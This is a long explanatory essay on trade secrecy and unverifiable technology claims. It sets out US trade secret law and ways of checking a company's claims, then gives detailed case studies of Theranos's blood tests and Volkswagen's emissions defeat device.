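# Trade secrecy and unverifiable technology claims: AI developers compared with earlier companies

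## Trade secrets and the checking of technical claims

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Recipes, source code, customer lists and manufacturing methods can all qualify. Companies rely on trade secrecy to stop rivals from copying work that cost a lot to produce. They also make performance claims, which are statements about what a technology does and how well or safely it does it. When a company cites secrecy as its reason for not showing how a product works or what the tests found, buyers, courts and regulators must decide whether to believe its claims without that evidence. Regulators in 2026 face this problem with the developers of artificial intelligence (AI), but makers of aircraft, drugs, cars and medical tests posed it long before AI.

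### What the law protects

Two statutes supply most of US trade secret law. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some version; WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, publishes its text with the drafters' comments. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a federal civil claim, and the federal definition now stands in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). The two are almost identical in substance, according to Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. Under either one, an owner has to show that:

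- the information has actual or potential economic value because it is secret;
- other people who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means;
- the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

Trade secrets involve no application, register or advance examination, and a court usually looks at these elements only once a dispute has begun. None of the elements concerns whether the technology works. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) points out that the legal tests measure only what the information is worth to the firm, and that a firm may value secrecy for evidence of its own wrongdoing at least as highly as secrecy for a good invention.

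Trade secret law forbids people to acquire a secret by theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breach of a duty of confidence, but it expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering (working backward from a product to how its maker produced it). Someone who buys a product and tests it to check a claim has therefore not violated trade secret law, though a sales contract may add restrictions. An owner can also show the secret to someone in confidence without losing protection. According to the drafters' comments on the Uniform Act, controlled disclosure to employees and licensees is consistent with secrecy. A company may reasonably fear a leak if it lets a regulator examine a secret, but the examination itself does not end the protection.

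A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish a description full enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. In return, the government gives the inventor a right to exclude everyone else, including people who later invent the same thing independently, for a term that is now twenty years. A trade secret has no fixed term and ends when any of its legal elements fails, according to the US patent office's guide *Trade secret policy*.

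The leading case on the choice between patents and trade secrets is the Supreme Court's judgment in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation, spent over $1 million, and by 1966 could grow one 17 inches across, which no one had done before. Former employees then joined a new competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Harshaw's parent company, Kewanee, sued under Ohio's trade secret law. The Court held that federal patent law did not displace the state law, so a company with a patentable invention may keep it secret instead of patenting it. Harshaw's customers could measure a crystal without learning how Harshaw had grown it.

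### The recipe and the evidence

A company can withhold the details of its technology, such as its design, code or training data, and can separately withhold the evidence for its performance claims, such as test results and error rates.

Suppose a firm sells a hot sauce made to a secret recipe and prints on the label that the sauce contains no peanuts. A laboratory can test a jar for peanut protein, and the firm can publish the report without revealing the recipe. Withholding the recipe is ordinary commercial caution, but the firm needs some other reason to withhold the test report, because a competitor would learn very little from it.

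The law does not draw this line clearly. The comments on the Uniform Act extend protection to research that proves a process will not work, since a competitor would pay to avoid repeating the failure. In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, Villasenor (2025) says that knowledge gained in testing about how to improve an AI system can qualify too. Freedom of information law, which lets the public request records that federal agencies hold, defines a trade secret more narrowly, as something like a recipe: a plan, formula, process or device used in making something. But agencies may also withhold "confidential" commercial information. Buccafusco and colleagues recount that agencies rarely did so unless release would cause the company substantial competitive harm, until the Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019. Now it is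 largely enough that the company treats the information as private, and a company with bad test results has good reason to do so.

There are technical difficulties as well. Some evidence gives away part of the recipe. Companies that extract gas by hydraulic fracturing have refused to release even the names of their chemicals, on the ground that rivals could work out the process from them. Price and Rai (2021), in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*, describe researchers who sent repeated queries to a simple machine-learning model that its owner offered as a service. A few thousand pairs of queries and answers were enough to train a near-copy. (Commentators doubted at the time that this would work on more complex models.)

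Other claims are harder to check without knowing how the product was made. A medical model's published accuracy may be correct for the patients on whom its developer tested it. If most of those patients were wealthy and of similar ethnic background, the model may do worse at a hospital that serves other people, and an outsider who knows nothing about the training data would struggle to predict this. The peanut claim is easier to check because it concerns one measurable property of a finished product. Checkers need to know more about how a product was made when a claim extends further beyond the test conditions.

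### Four levels of access

How much a checker can establish depends on what the checker can see, and there are roughly four levels.

An output test examines only a product's behaviour, not its design or code. Anyone who can buy the sauce can run one without the maker's cooperation. If a laboratory picks 300 jars at random and finds no peanut in any of them, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one jar in 100 is contaminated. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance of drawing 300 clean jars would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or roughly 5%. This result is useful, but it applies only to the stock the jars came from. It doesn't cover next year's batch, or what the maker would ship if it knew which jars were going to the laboratory.

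Outcome data are records of what happened after people used a product, such as reports of allergic reactions. They can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for, and they especially suit predictive products, because investigators can compare each forecast with what happened. However, people have to use the product before the data exist. The company or its customers often hold the records, and outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to the product. Price and Rai give the example of WAVE, a model that warns nurses when a hospital patient's vital signs are about to become unstable. The average period of instability fell substantially after WAVE was introduced, but response procedures for nurses were introduced with it, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the model. Shorter periods of instability also may not mean that patients did better.

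In a confidential inspection, someone bound not to publish the material (a regulator, a court's expert, or a hired evaluator) examines it directly. This is the only level of checking that lets a checker find the cause of a fault without making the secret public. In 1941, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered deadly contamination in sulfathiazole, an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Morten (2023) writes in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* that Winthrop had put the tableting machines for two different drugs side by side in one room, where workers could easily mix them up. Winthrop falsely told the FDA that the problem affected a single lot, a claim that a laboratory could not have refuted by testing a few clean tablets.

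The weakness of inspection is that everyone else must trust the inspector. Merck's painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes, and Merck had given the FDA data that indicated these risks several years before the danger became known. The data was secret, so independent researchers who might have noticed what the FDA missed could not see it. Buccafusco and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people may have died as a result.

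Full publication lets anybody repeat the analysis and look for errors, including rivals with a strong motive to find them. However, it ends the secret and does not guarantee that a claim is true. In 1980, a five-sentence letter in a medical journal concluded from little data that opioid treatment for chronic pain carried a low risk of addiction. Other authors cited it hundreds of times, and Price and Rai count it as a likely contributor to the opioid epidemic. Machine learning poses a further difficulty because experts who have the algorithm, the training data and the finished model may still be unable to follow why the model produces a given answer.

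### The dispute over secrecy

One argument for trade secrecy is that fewer firms will pay to develop an algorithm if an employee can take it to a competitor for nothing. The *Kewanee* judgment adds that, without legal protection, companies would spend more on guarding their knowledge and share it with fewer people, and that small firms would suffer most.

Defenders of secrecy also argue that it can coexist with oversight. In IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy* (2019), the lawyer James Pooley blames the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos on greed, hubris and credulous investors rather than on trade secret law. Pooley's model is drug regulation, in which companies confidentially show their formulas and test data to qualified officials and the public relies on the officials' verdict. Villasenor is warier of regulators and would strictly limit what AI companies must disclose to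 them, partly because a government database of trade secrets would attract foreign hackers. Villasenor still argues that secrecy should not shield a company from liability, and that outside experts can examine source code under a court's protective order.

Critics reply that secrecy now covers far more than inventions. Morten describes federal agencies that hold large stores of safety data but publish little of it because they mistakenly believe trade secret law always forbids them to. Morten argues that most major regulators have some power to publish, although particular statutes restrict it and the Constitution's protection of property can make publishing expensive. Morten proposes a middle course between confidential inspection and full publication, in which agencies would give researchers and public-interest groups conditional access to the data and keep competitors out. Amy Kapczynski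 goes further, arguing that the state may make disclosure a condition of selling a product whenever the information helps show what the product is.

Price and Rai are concerned with the damage to research. They imagine a model that predicts how patients will respond to a drug partly from what they eat for breakfast. The link could be a statistical accident, a sign that people who eat certain breakfasts take their pills more reliably, or a real discovery, since grapefruit does interfere with some drugs. Scientists who could see the training data might be able to tell which. Price and Rai take seriously the objection that only performance matters, given that doctors prescribe many drugs whose workings nobody understands. They respond that some insight into a model's inputs helps to show whether its performance will last in new settings.

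Neither camp objects to confidential inspection, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Pooley thinks the drug model has worked fairly well but doubts that it would carry over to AI, where the software changes as it learns and an agency would struggle to test for everything that might go wrong. Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that courts and agencies have the resources to carry out such inspections across the economy, and they see no easy substitute. Somebody has to examine a secret properly to know whether it deserves protection, and if officials cannot, the alternative is to show it to outsiders, which may destroy the secret. How well each kind of checking works is largely an empirical question, and there is a century of experience to draw on.

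### Earlier cases as evidence

Past cases can help show how false claims survive behind secrecy, what ends them, and how far AI developers resemble earlier firms. A case is useful if the record shows what the company claimed, what it refused or failed to disclose, and how the truth came out. Several well-documented cases qualify, and the truth came out differently in each. Former employees, a reporter and government inspectors exposed Theranos. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road instead of in the laboratory. Criminal defendants asked courts to open the code of breath testers and DNA-matching software, while independent reviewers pressed the drug company Roche for its full trial reports on the influenza drug Tamiflu. Hospital records provided a check on a sepsis alarm from the medical software company Epic, as did experience in schools on a weapons scanner from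 the security firm Evolv. The Wright brothers are included because they also refused to show their machine, even though their claim was true.

The detection lag for a false or overstated claim is the time from the company's first public claim to the first public evidence against it. The measured lags are probably shorter than the true average because they exclude false claims that have never been exposed. For the same reason, they cannot be used to estimate how often secretive companies make false claims.

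## Theranos and its blood tests

Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, offered to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip instead of vials drawn from a vein. In September 2013 it announced that it would sell them in the stores of Walgreens, a national pharmacy chain. A Wall Street Journal article timed to the launch credited Theranos with devices that automated more than 1,000 tests and were more accurate than conventional methods. In June 2014 Fortune magazine reported that the company offered more than 200 tests without a syringe and bought no analyzers from other companies. Theranos put articles like these in the binders it sent to investors, who supplied more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015.

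Theranos used its own analyzers for at most 12 of the 200-odd tests on its menu, according to the US securities regulator's complaint against the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani (SEC, 2018). It ran those 12 on an older machine, the Edison, which could do only immunochemistry (tests that use antibodies to detect a substance in the blood). It ran another 50 to 60 on other manufacturers' machines, which its engineers had altered to accept small samples. For the remaining 100 or more, Theranos used standard laboratory equipment or sent the blood elsewhere. Holmes and Balwani had told Walgreens that a newer machine, the miniLab, could perform about 90% of the tests a large central laboratory could, but Theranos never used it to process a patient's sample.

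Visitors had little chance of noticing that Theranos used other companies' machines. In the summer of 2013, Walgreens executives gave finger-prick samples in a room where employees had set out two Theranos machines. Employees then ran some of the tests on altered machines from other companies without telling the executives. When potential investors took a doctor's order to a Walgreens store to try the service, employees removed from the order any test that Theranos could not do from a finger prick. Balwani had laboratory staff use code names for the other companies' machines to hide them even from colleagues.

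The cardiologist Eric Topol tried the system in October 2013 and told Park (2016), a reporter for Time, that he was not allowed near the equipment. Someone took the drop of blood to a back room, and about 15 minutes later the results arrived on Topol's phone. He was impressed that they closely matched a conventional test from a few weeks before. Theranos passed this output test, but one person's results on one day give very little information about an error rate, and Topol could not know whose machine had produced them.

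### Trade secrets as an answer

When Roger Parloff, who wrote the Fortune article, asked how the technology worked, Theranos replied that his questions were "getting into the realm of trade secret", as Marinova (2018) recounts in *The Big Lesson Silicon Valley Can Learn From the Theranos Scandal*. Eighteen months later, in *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) admitted that the article contained a "whopping false statement" about finger-prick testing. He did not think Holmes had told an outright lie. Roush (2015), in *How Theranos misled a Fortune reporter*, quotes Parloff as saying that the company misled him intentionally but that he was also at fault for not probing its opaque answers.

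Holmes gave a similar reason for not publishing in scientific journals, saying Theranos would lose its lead over competitors. At her criminal trial in November 2021, she testified that Theranos had kept quiet about the altered machines because its lawyers advised that the alterations were an invention the company had to protect as a trade secret, according to Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* (2021). Good Morning America quotes her as saying that large manufacturers such as Siemens had more engineers and could easily have copied the work. According to Fierce Biotech, she said Theranos had told the FDA about the alterations, but not Walgreens or the investors.

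The trade-secret explanation is partly plausible. A method for making a Siemens analyzer work on a tiny sample could well meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and just knowing that someone had done it might have helped Siemens. But if Theranos could tell the FDA without giving up the secret, it could also have told Walgreens under a confidentiality agreement. Protecting the alterations also did not require Holmes and Balwani to tell an investor that Theranos made all its own analyzers, as the SEC alleges they did. Knowing that the company's own machines ran only 12 tests would not have helped a competitor build one.

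### A laboratory or a device

US regulators treated a blood test differently depending on who ran it. A company that sold an analyzer or a test kit to other laboratories generally needed FDA clearance or approval and had to submit evidence that the product worked. A laboratory that developed a test and ran it only on its own premises usually had to do neither, because the FDA had long chosen not to enforce its device rules against these "laboratory developed tests". Such a laboratory still needed a certificate from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments.

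Certification mainly covers how a laboratory operates. CMS inspects staffing, procedures and quality control, and the laboratory must take part in proficiency testing, in which many laboratories analyze samples from the same batch and an outside program compares their results. However, no outside reviewer has to approve a new in-house test before the laboratory uses it on patients.

Theranos originally planned to put its machines in Walgreens stores. Walgreens executives warned in 2011 that this might require FDA approval, so the two companies rewrote their contract in 2012. At first, stores would only collect blood and ship it to Theranos's laboratories, and the machines would move into the stores once the FDA approved them. This let Theranos describe its products as laboratory developed tests and start selling them.

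The FDA did not accept the description. According to the SEC, FDA officials told Holmes and Balwani in meetings and letters from late 2013 onward that the analyzer and tests needed clearance or approval. Holmes and Balwani agreed to submit everything for review but kept telling investors that they were doing so voluntarily. The gap was therefore partly one of enforcement, since Theranos went on selling tests for well over a year after the agency had stated its view. *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* (Parloff, 2016) reports that in the fall of 2015 the company stopped taking finger-prick samples for all but one test, after an FDA inspector judged that its finger-prick collection tube was an "uncleared medical device".

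### How the claims came apart

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, raised the first prominent public doubts in early 2015. On January 5, he searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for Theranos. Newspapers and magazines had covered the company widely, but he found only two papers with Theranos employees among their authors, both on unrelated subjects. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015) used its title phrase for innovation that companies promote through announcements and press coverage while publishing little or nothing that other scientists can review. Ioannidis had shown that outsiders could not check Theranos's claims, but he had not shown that the claims were false. According to *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research* (Keown, 2017), Theranos's counsel then suggested that he recant and write an article with Holmes arguing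 that FDA clearance was the best possible evidence for a blood test, but he declined.

People inside the company already knew more. Tyler Shultz, a grandson of the Theranos director George Shultz, and Erika Cheung, a recent graduate, worked in its laboratory until 2014. Like other employees, they had signed non-disclosure agreements, contracts not to reveal confidential information, and Theranos's lawyers pursued both after they left. Rogal (2021) argues in *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal* that the company built a culture of secrecy and intimidation to avoid exposure. Anti-retaliation statutes, trade secret statutes and contract law offered employees some protection, but Rogal concludes that this protection was not easy to use or certain to apply.

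An employee who has seen a machine fail its checks cannot be sure whether a judge will treat the record of the failure as evidence of wrongdoing or as company property. That uncertainty can delay disclosure even when the employee would win in court. The employee would have to pay lawyers to find out, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to sue. About a year and a half passed between the two employees' departures and the first public report that the technology fell short, though nobody can say how much of that delay the agreements caused.

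In 2016 Congress gave people immunity from trade secret liability when they report suspected crimes to the government in confidence. *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes the change as a response to the misuse of non-disclosure agreements. The immunity came too late for Shultz and Cheung, and it does not cover disclosures to reporters, one of whom Shultz had spoken to.

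That reporter was John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, whose first article on Theranos appeared in October 2015. A former senior employee told him that in December 2014 the company was routinely using the Edison for only 15 tests, and some employees doubted its accuracy, according to Muckraker Farm's *How Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (2015). The SEC later put the number at 12, close to the employee's figure. Carreyrou faced threats of lawsuits, and some of his sources faced pressure to retract their statements. The detection lag, from the launch in September 2013 to Carreyrou's first article, was about 25 months. Theranos had made much the same claims to Walgreens in private in 2010.

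After the article, Theranos promised to publish its data. Kwong (2016) notes in *The Importance of Transparency in Scientific Innovation* that the company had still not done so by the following May.

CMS inspectors visited the laboratory that same fall to review its certificate and follow up on a complaint. Cheung had written to the agency in September. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to Holmes and Balwani, listed five major failures to comply with federal requirements, one of which put patients in "immediate jeopardy". That failure concerned hematology, the testing of blood cells, and only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had a deficiency in that category, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. CMS also cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014, eight months after the public launch.

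The inspectors also had the laboratory's own quality-control records. Staff run a sample with known contents through a machine and check that the result falls within a range the laboratory has set. In October 2014, 29% of the checks on Theranos's devices fell outside the company's range, and the company kept using them. If the range was the usual two standard deviations from the average, a properly working machine would produce results outside it only about 5% of the time. The failure rate varied widely between tests. A test for a hormone that affects testosterone failed 87% of its checks in February 2015, MedCity News reported, and the prostate cancer test failed 22% in April and May, according to MD+DI (2016).

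Theranos told CMS that it would decide which patient results to void by taking its quality-control readings in batches of ten and calculating each batch's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If this exceeded 30%, Theranos would void the patient results from that period. At exactly 30%, and with ordinary random error, a machine measuring a true value of 100 would read below 70 or above 130 about a third of the time. CMS rejected the response, partly because Theranos had not said which periods it had reviewed or whether it had sent out corrected reports. Later in 2016 the company voided every patient result from the Edison. BTW Media points out that this does not show that each result was wrong.

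CMS first released the inspection report with heavy redactions and withheld its letter entirely, because Theranos said both contained trade secrets. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS releases Theranos letter, inspection report with more information*, the agency later decided that the redactions were excessive and published the letter and a fuller report. The restored passages showed that the company's devices often failed its own checks. The Journal had already obtained an unredacted copy by then. A rival could not have built an Edison from a list of failed checks, so Theranos was using trade secrecy here to withhold evidence about how well its devices worked.

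In March 2018, the SEC brought a case against Theranos over more than its statements about the machines. It alleged that the company had told investors it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when it took in little more than $100,000. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Holmes agreed to pay $500,000, give up voting control of the company and stay out of the leadership of public companies for ten years. She neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

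On January 3, 2022, after a trial of nearly four months, a federal jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, according to Medical Brief's *Theranos*. That July, another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients. Prosecutors had challenged tests for HIV, glucose, calcium and cholesterol, among others, according to FDLI's *United States v. Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh Balwani* (2023). Because the verdicts on defrauding patients differed, the inspection records are better evidence of the tests' accuracy than Holmes's conviction.

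### How much secrecy was to blame

Ioannidis, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan later examined whether Theranos was unusual by counting the publications of 47 health "unicorns", start-ups that had reached a valuation of at least $1 billion. MedCity News (2019) reported that the 18 still-private companies had published 425 papers, 34 of them highly cited, and that the 29 that had been sold or listed had published 413, 47 of them highly cited. Healthcare Dive reported that 10 of the 18 and 12 of the 29 had no highly cited papers.

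One investor objected to Forbes that the sample leaned toward digital companies rather than biological ones. Cahan replied that digital health companies made up less than a third of it. Another investor said that publication is only a small part of what keeps private research rigorous. According to The Stanford Daily, Ioannidis answered that he was not asking start-ups to give up their secrets, and that a single well-documented paper might be enough. Citations are a crude measure because they count attention, and a product can work without attracting any. The study therefore does not show that these companies' claims were false, but it does suggest that investors will pay a great deal without published evidence. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of start-ups that analyze patients' voices with AI, cites research that found publishing had no effect on a company's valuation.

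This seems to support Pooley's view that trade secret law was not the main problem. Pooley points out in IPWatchdog that Apple also relies on secrecy and non-disclosure agreements, but without promoting technology that doesn't exist. The Wright brothers, too, were secretive about a machine that worked. Pooley thinks Theranos might never have happened if its investors and partners had insisted on understanding the technology. Its best-known directors included two former secretaries of state and a retired general, none of whom had a medical background.

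Yet in the same article Pooley calls secrecy the "most important enabler" of the fraud, and I think that remark deserves more weight than he gives it.

 

Parloff asked how the technology worked and was told that it was a trade secret. The general counsel of a grocery chain that had also signed up with Theranos asked about a rumor of technical trouble, and Holmes and Balwani said there was none. Walgreens deserves less sympathy, since it could have made a confidential inspection a condition of the contract and, by Kwong's account, may not have investigated thoroughly. Trade secret law gave Theranos a respectable reason to refuse to answer questions and a means of threatening the employees who knew the answers. Both probably made the detection lag longer, though the law did not cause anyone at Theranos to lie.

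### What an outside comparison could show

Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues checked Theranos's blood tests without the company's help. They recruited 60 healthy adults around Phoenix, Arizona, in the last week of July 2015, and compared Theranos with the two largest US testing companies, Quest and LabCorp, on 22 common measurements, including blood counts and cholesterol. They published their results in March 2016 in *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*.

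Each volunteer gave blood four times within six and a half hours, first from a vein at a clinic, then by finger prick at two Theranos sites, and finally from a vein again. The team divided the vein blood into tubes and sent six samples per person to Quest and six to LabCorp. Theranos received the two finger-prick samples. The team deliberately treated all three services as black boxes.

Theranos reported 12.2% of its measurements as outside the normal range, compared with 8.3% for LabCorp and 7.5% for Quest. The odds of an abnormal result were 1.6 times as high at Theranos (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 1.8). In healthy people, extra abnormal results can lead to needless follow-up tests and doctor visits. Theranos also failed to return 2.2% of its measurements, compared with 0.2% for LabCorp and none for Quest.

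Many of the results agreed reasonably well across the three services, but the cholesterol results did not. At a total cholesterol of 200 mg/dl, Theranos's results were 9.3% low, or about 181, while Quest's and LabCorp's were within 1.9% of each other. The federal limit for total error on this test is 10%, including both consistent bias and random error, so Theranos's bias left almost no room for random error. Doctors use cholesterol levels to decide whether to prescribe statins, so a result that is too low could lead them to leave a patient untreated.

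Kidd and colleagues did not know which analyzers Theranos used, so they could not tell whether the differences came from the finger prick, the handling of the samples or the analyzers. According to the SEC's later account, the Edison ran only immunochemistry tests, so it could not have produced the 14 of 22 measurements that belonged to the blood count. The study therefore mostly tested other companies' machines, which Theranos may have altered, and provides little evidence about the Edison.

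A comparison on split samples would have been more precise. A tester would draw blood from a patient's vein, divide it, and send part to Theranos and part to an established laboratory, under coded labels so that neither could give the samples special care. Theranos would also receive a finger-prick sample taken at the same sitting. If its results agreed with the laboratory's for the vein blood but not for the finger-prick blood, the problem was probably in how the blood was collected. Poor agreement on both samples would probably mean a problem in the analysis.

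Comparing the two laboratories' results would not take many patients. Suppose the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 10% across patients. With 30 patients, the standard error of the average difference is 10% divided by the square root of 30, or about 1.8%, so a bias of 9% would be detectable at about five standard errors. Measuring how often the test missed disease would take more patients, including sick ones. The published results would list the size of the error on each test without revealing anything about the cartridges, chemistry or software.

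Such a comparison would have tested whether Theranos could get accurate results from a finger prick, but not whether it got them on its own machines, because an accurate result from an altered Siemens analyzer looks the same on paper as one from an Edison. To check that, Walgreens or an investor would have needed someone bound by confidentiality to follow a sample into the laboratory and see which machine it went into.

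## Volkswagen and the emissions test

Theranos kept testers away from its machines, but Volkswagen sold its diesel cars to anyone, and government laboratories could measure the exhaust with their own instruments. Volkswagen's false claim still lasted about three times as long as Theranos's. The company told US customers and regulators that its "clean diesel" cars met the federal limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. The cars met the limit in the laboratory, but *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that they emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

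The difference came from the engine software, which detected the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Under US law, this is a defeat device, meaning a feature that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. There are a few exceptions, such as features that protect the vehicle from damage or only help the engine start.

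Volkswagen had a commercial reason to cheat, because every way of cutting a diesel engine's NOx has a drawback. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine produces more soot, which clogs the filter. A trap can store the NOx, but the engine has to burn extra fuel to empty it. Injecting urea into the exhaust works better, but the car needs a urea tank, which takes up space and has to be refilled. In its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that its engine managers had concluded around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would meet the stricter 2007 limits and attract enough American buyers.

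### How the car detected the test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA for each model it sells in the United States, and another from the California Air Resources Board for each model it sells in California. To get them, the manufacturer submits results from a standard test. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its drive wheels turn, and a driver follows a speed prescribed for every second. The main city cycle, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km at an average of about 34 km/h.

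Regulators publish the emissions test procedure so that every manufacturer faces the same test and any laboratory can repeat it. But this also means manufacturers know exactly how their cars will be tested. General Motors had already exploited this in the early 1990s. Laboratories ran the test with the air conditioning off, and the company set Cadillac engines to switch to a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

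Volkswagen's detector was much more elaborate. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, reconstructed it from the software of the engine control unit, a small computer made by the supplier Bosch. In the version they describe in most detail, it worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set limits, as they usually were, the car started in test mode.
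2. The software then tracked how long the car had been moving and how far it had gone.
3. It compared these two numbers with pairs of stored curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test. If the car strayed outside a pair, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip.
4. Once it had ruled out every test, the software switched the car to road mode.

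If a driver joins a highway and covers 10 km in the first six minutes, the software can rule out the FTP-75, because that distance would take almost 18 minutes at the test's average speed. Test mode could also end when a timer ran out or the engine had turned a set number of times. The 2007 version of the software stored five pairs of curves, and later versions stored up to ten.

Some of the later curves were so loose that one pair fitted ten different official tests. Such a pair would also fit many ordinary trips, so the software included a steering check. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for about a second, the car could not be on a dynamometer, where nobody needs to steer.

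Together, these checks produced a single signal, which other parts of the engine software used to choose between two groups of settings. These settings controlled, among other things, how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated.

A car would fail the emissions test if its software misidentified the test as ordinary driving. The opposite error was less serious, since it only made the car run cleaner than Volkswagen wanted. In 2012, however, exhaust parts began to fail on customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. According to the plea agreement, they decided to start the cars in road mode instead and to use the steering wheel to recognize tests more reliably. A senior manager approved the steering check in April 2013. Volkswagen later added it to cars already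 on the road through a software update, which it told regulators and customers was an improvement.

### Three cars on the road

The first public evidence against Volkswagen came from a small study. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to know how European-designed diesels sold in the United States performed in ordinary driving. It hired a team at West Virginia University. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

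Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five California routes that covered highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also had two of the cars take the standard test at the Air Resources Board's laboratory.

| Car | NOx control | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit | Standard laboratory test |
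|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | 15 to 35 | Below the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 5 to 20 | Below the limit |
| C | Urea injection | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not part of the laboratory tests |

Cars A and B were both Volkswagens. In the laboratory, car A emitted about half the permitted amount of NOx and car B a little over a third. Cold starts could not explain the higher emissions on the road, because a cold engine usually emits more NOx and only the laboratory test included a cold start. The team had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

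Car C was a useful comparison because it showed that a diesel could meet the American limit in ordinary city and highway driving. But it exceeded the limit tenfold on the mountain road, so a high reading does not prove cheating. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but met it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to about 120 km/h.

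Thompson and colleagues looked for engineering explanations. Car A emitted even more NOx while it was burning soot out of its filter, and they speculated that this process kept the NOx trap from emptying. They limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. They found that two of the cars performed differently on the road than in the laboratory, but did not establish why.

### From the study to the confession

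Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. According to the plea agreement, engineers formed a task force to answer regulators' questions, and managers decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In April, the task force told a manager how large the fines might be if regulators found the device. In October, employees told the Air Resources Board that driving patterns and technical problems explained the high readings.

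Volkswagen also began a recall in December 2014 to fix the cars with a software update, but when California officials tested repaired cars the following spring, NOx emissions had fallen only slightly. The Air Resources Board kept testing and asked increasingly specific questions, and none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results.

Regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. The company could not sell the cars without certificates, so it could no longer wait out their questions. On August 18, 2015, managers approved a script that concealed the defeat device, for a meeting with the Air Resources Board the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted on September 3 that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA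 made its accusation public on September 18, in a joint announcement with California titled *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

Volkswagen was promoting the cars in the United States as "green diesel" by November 2007. The West Virginia report of May 2014 identified the cars only by letter. The detection lag was about six and a half years if it ends with that report, or nearly eight if it ends when the authorities publicly named Volkswagen. By then the company had sold about 585,000 of the vehicles in the United States. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

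### Closed code and the duty to declare

Outsiders could not see the engine code. According to Contag and colleagues, Bosch wrote it, and carmakers adapted it to each model by changing the stored settings. Bosch's technical documents were not public either, though many leaked to hobbyists who modify engines for more power.

Regulators had a right to know much more than the public. US rules required manufacturers to list for the EPA every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any feature that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response (ICCT, 2016). They also had to state what each device sensed and justify its use. The European Union defined a defeat device in almost the same way but had different rules on disclosure and penalties.

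This was a limited form of confidential inspection, because officials examined the manufacturer's description rather than the code. Volkswagen employees met the officials and described the emission controls in detail but left out the defeat device. Closed code helped hide the device from outsiders, but Volkswagen hid it from the EPA by lying, which trade secret law did not permit.

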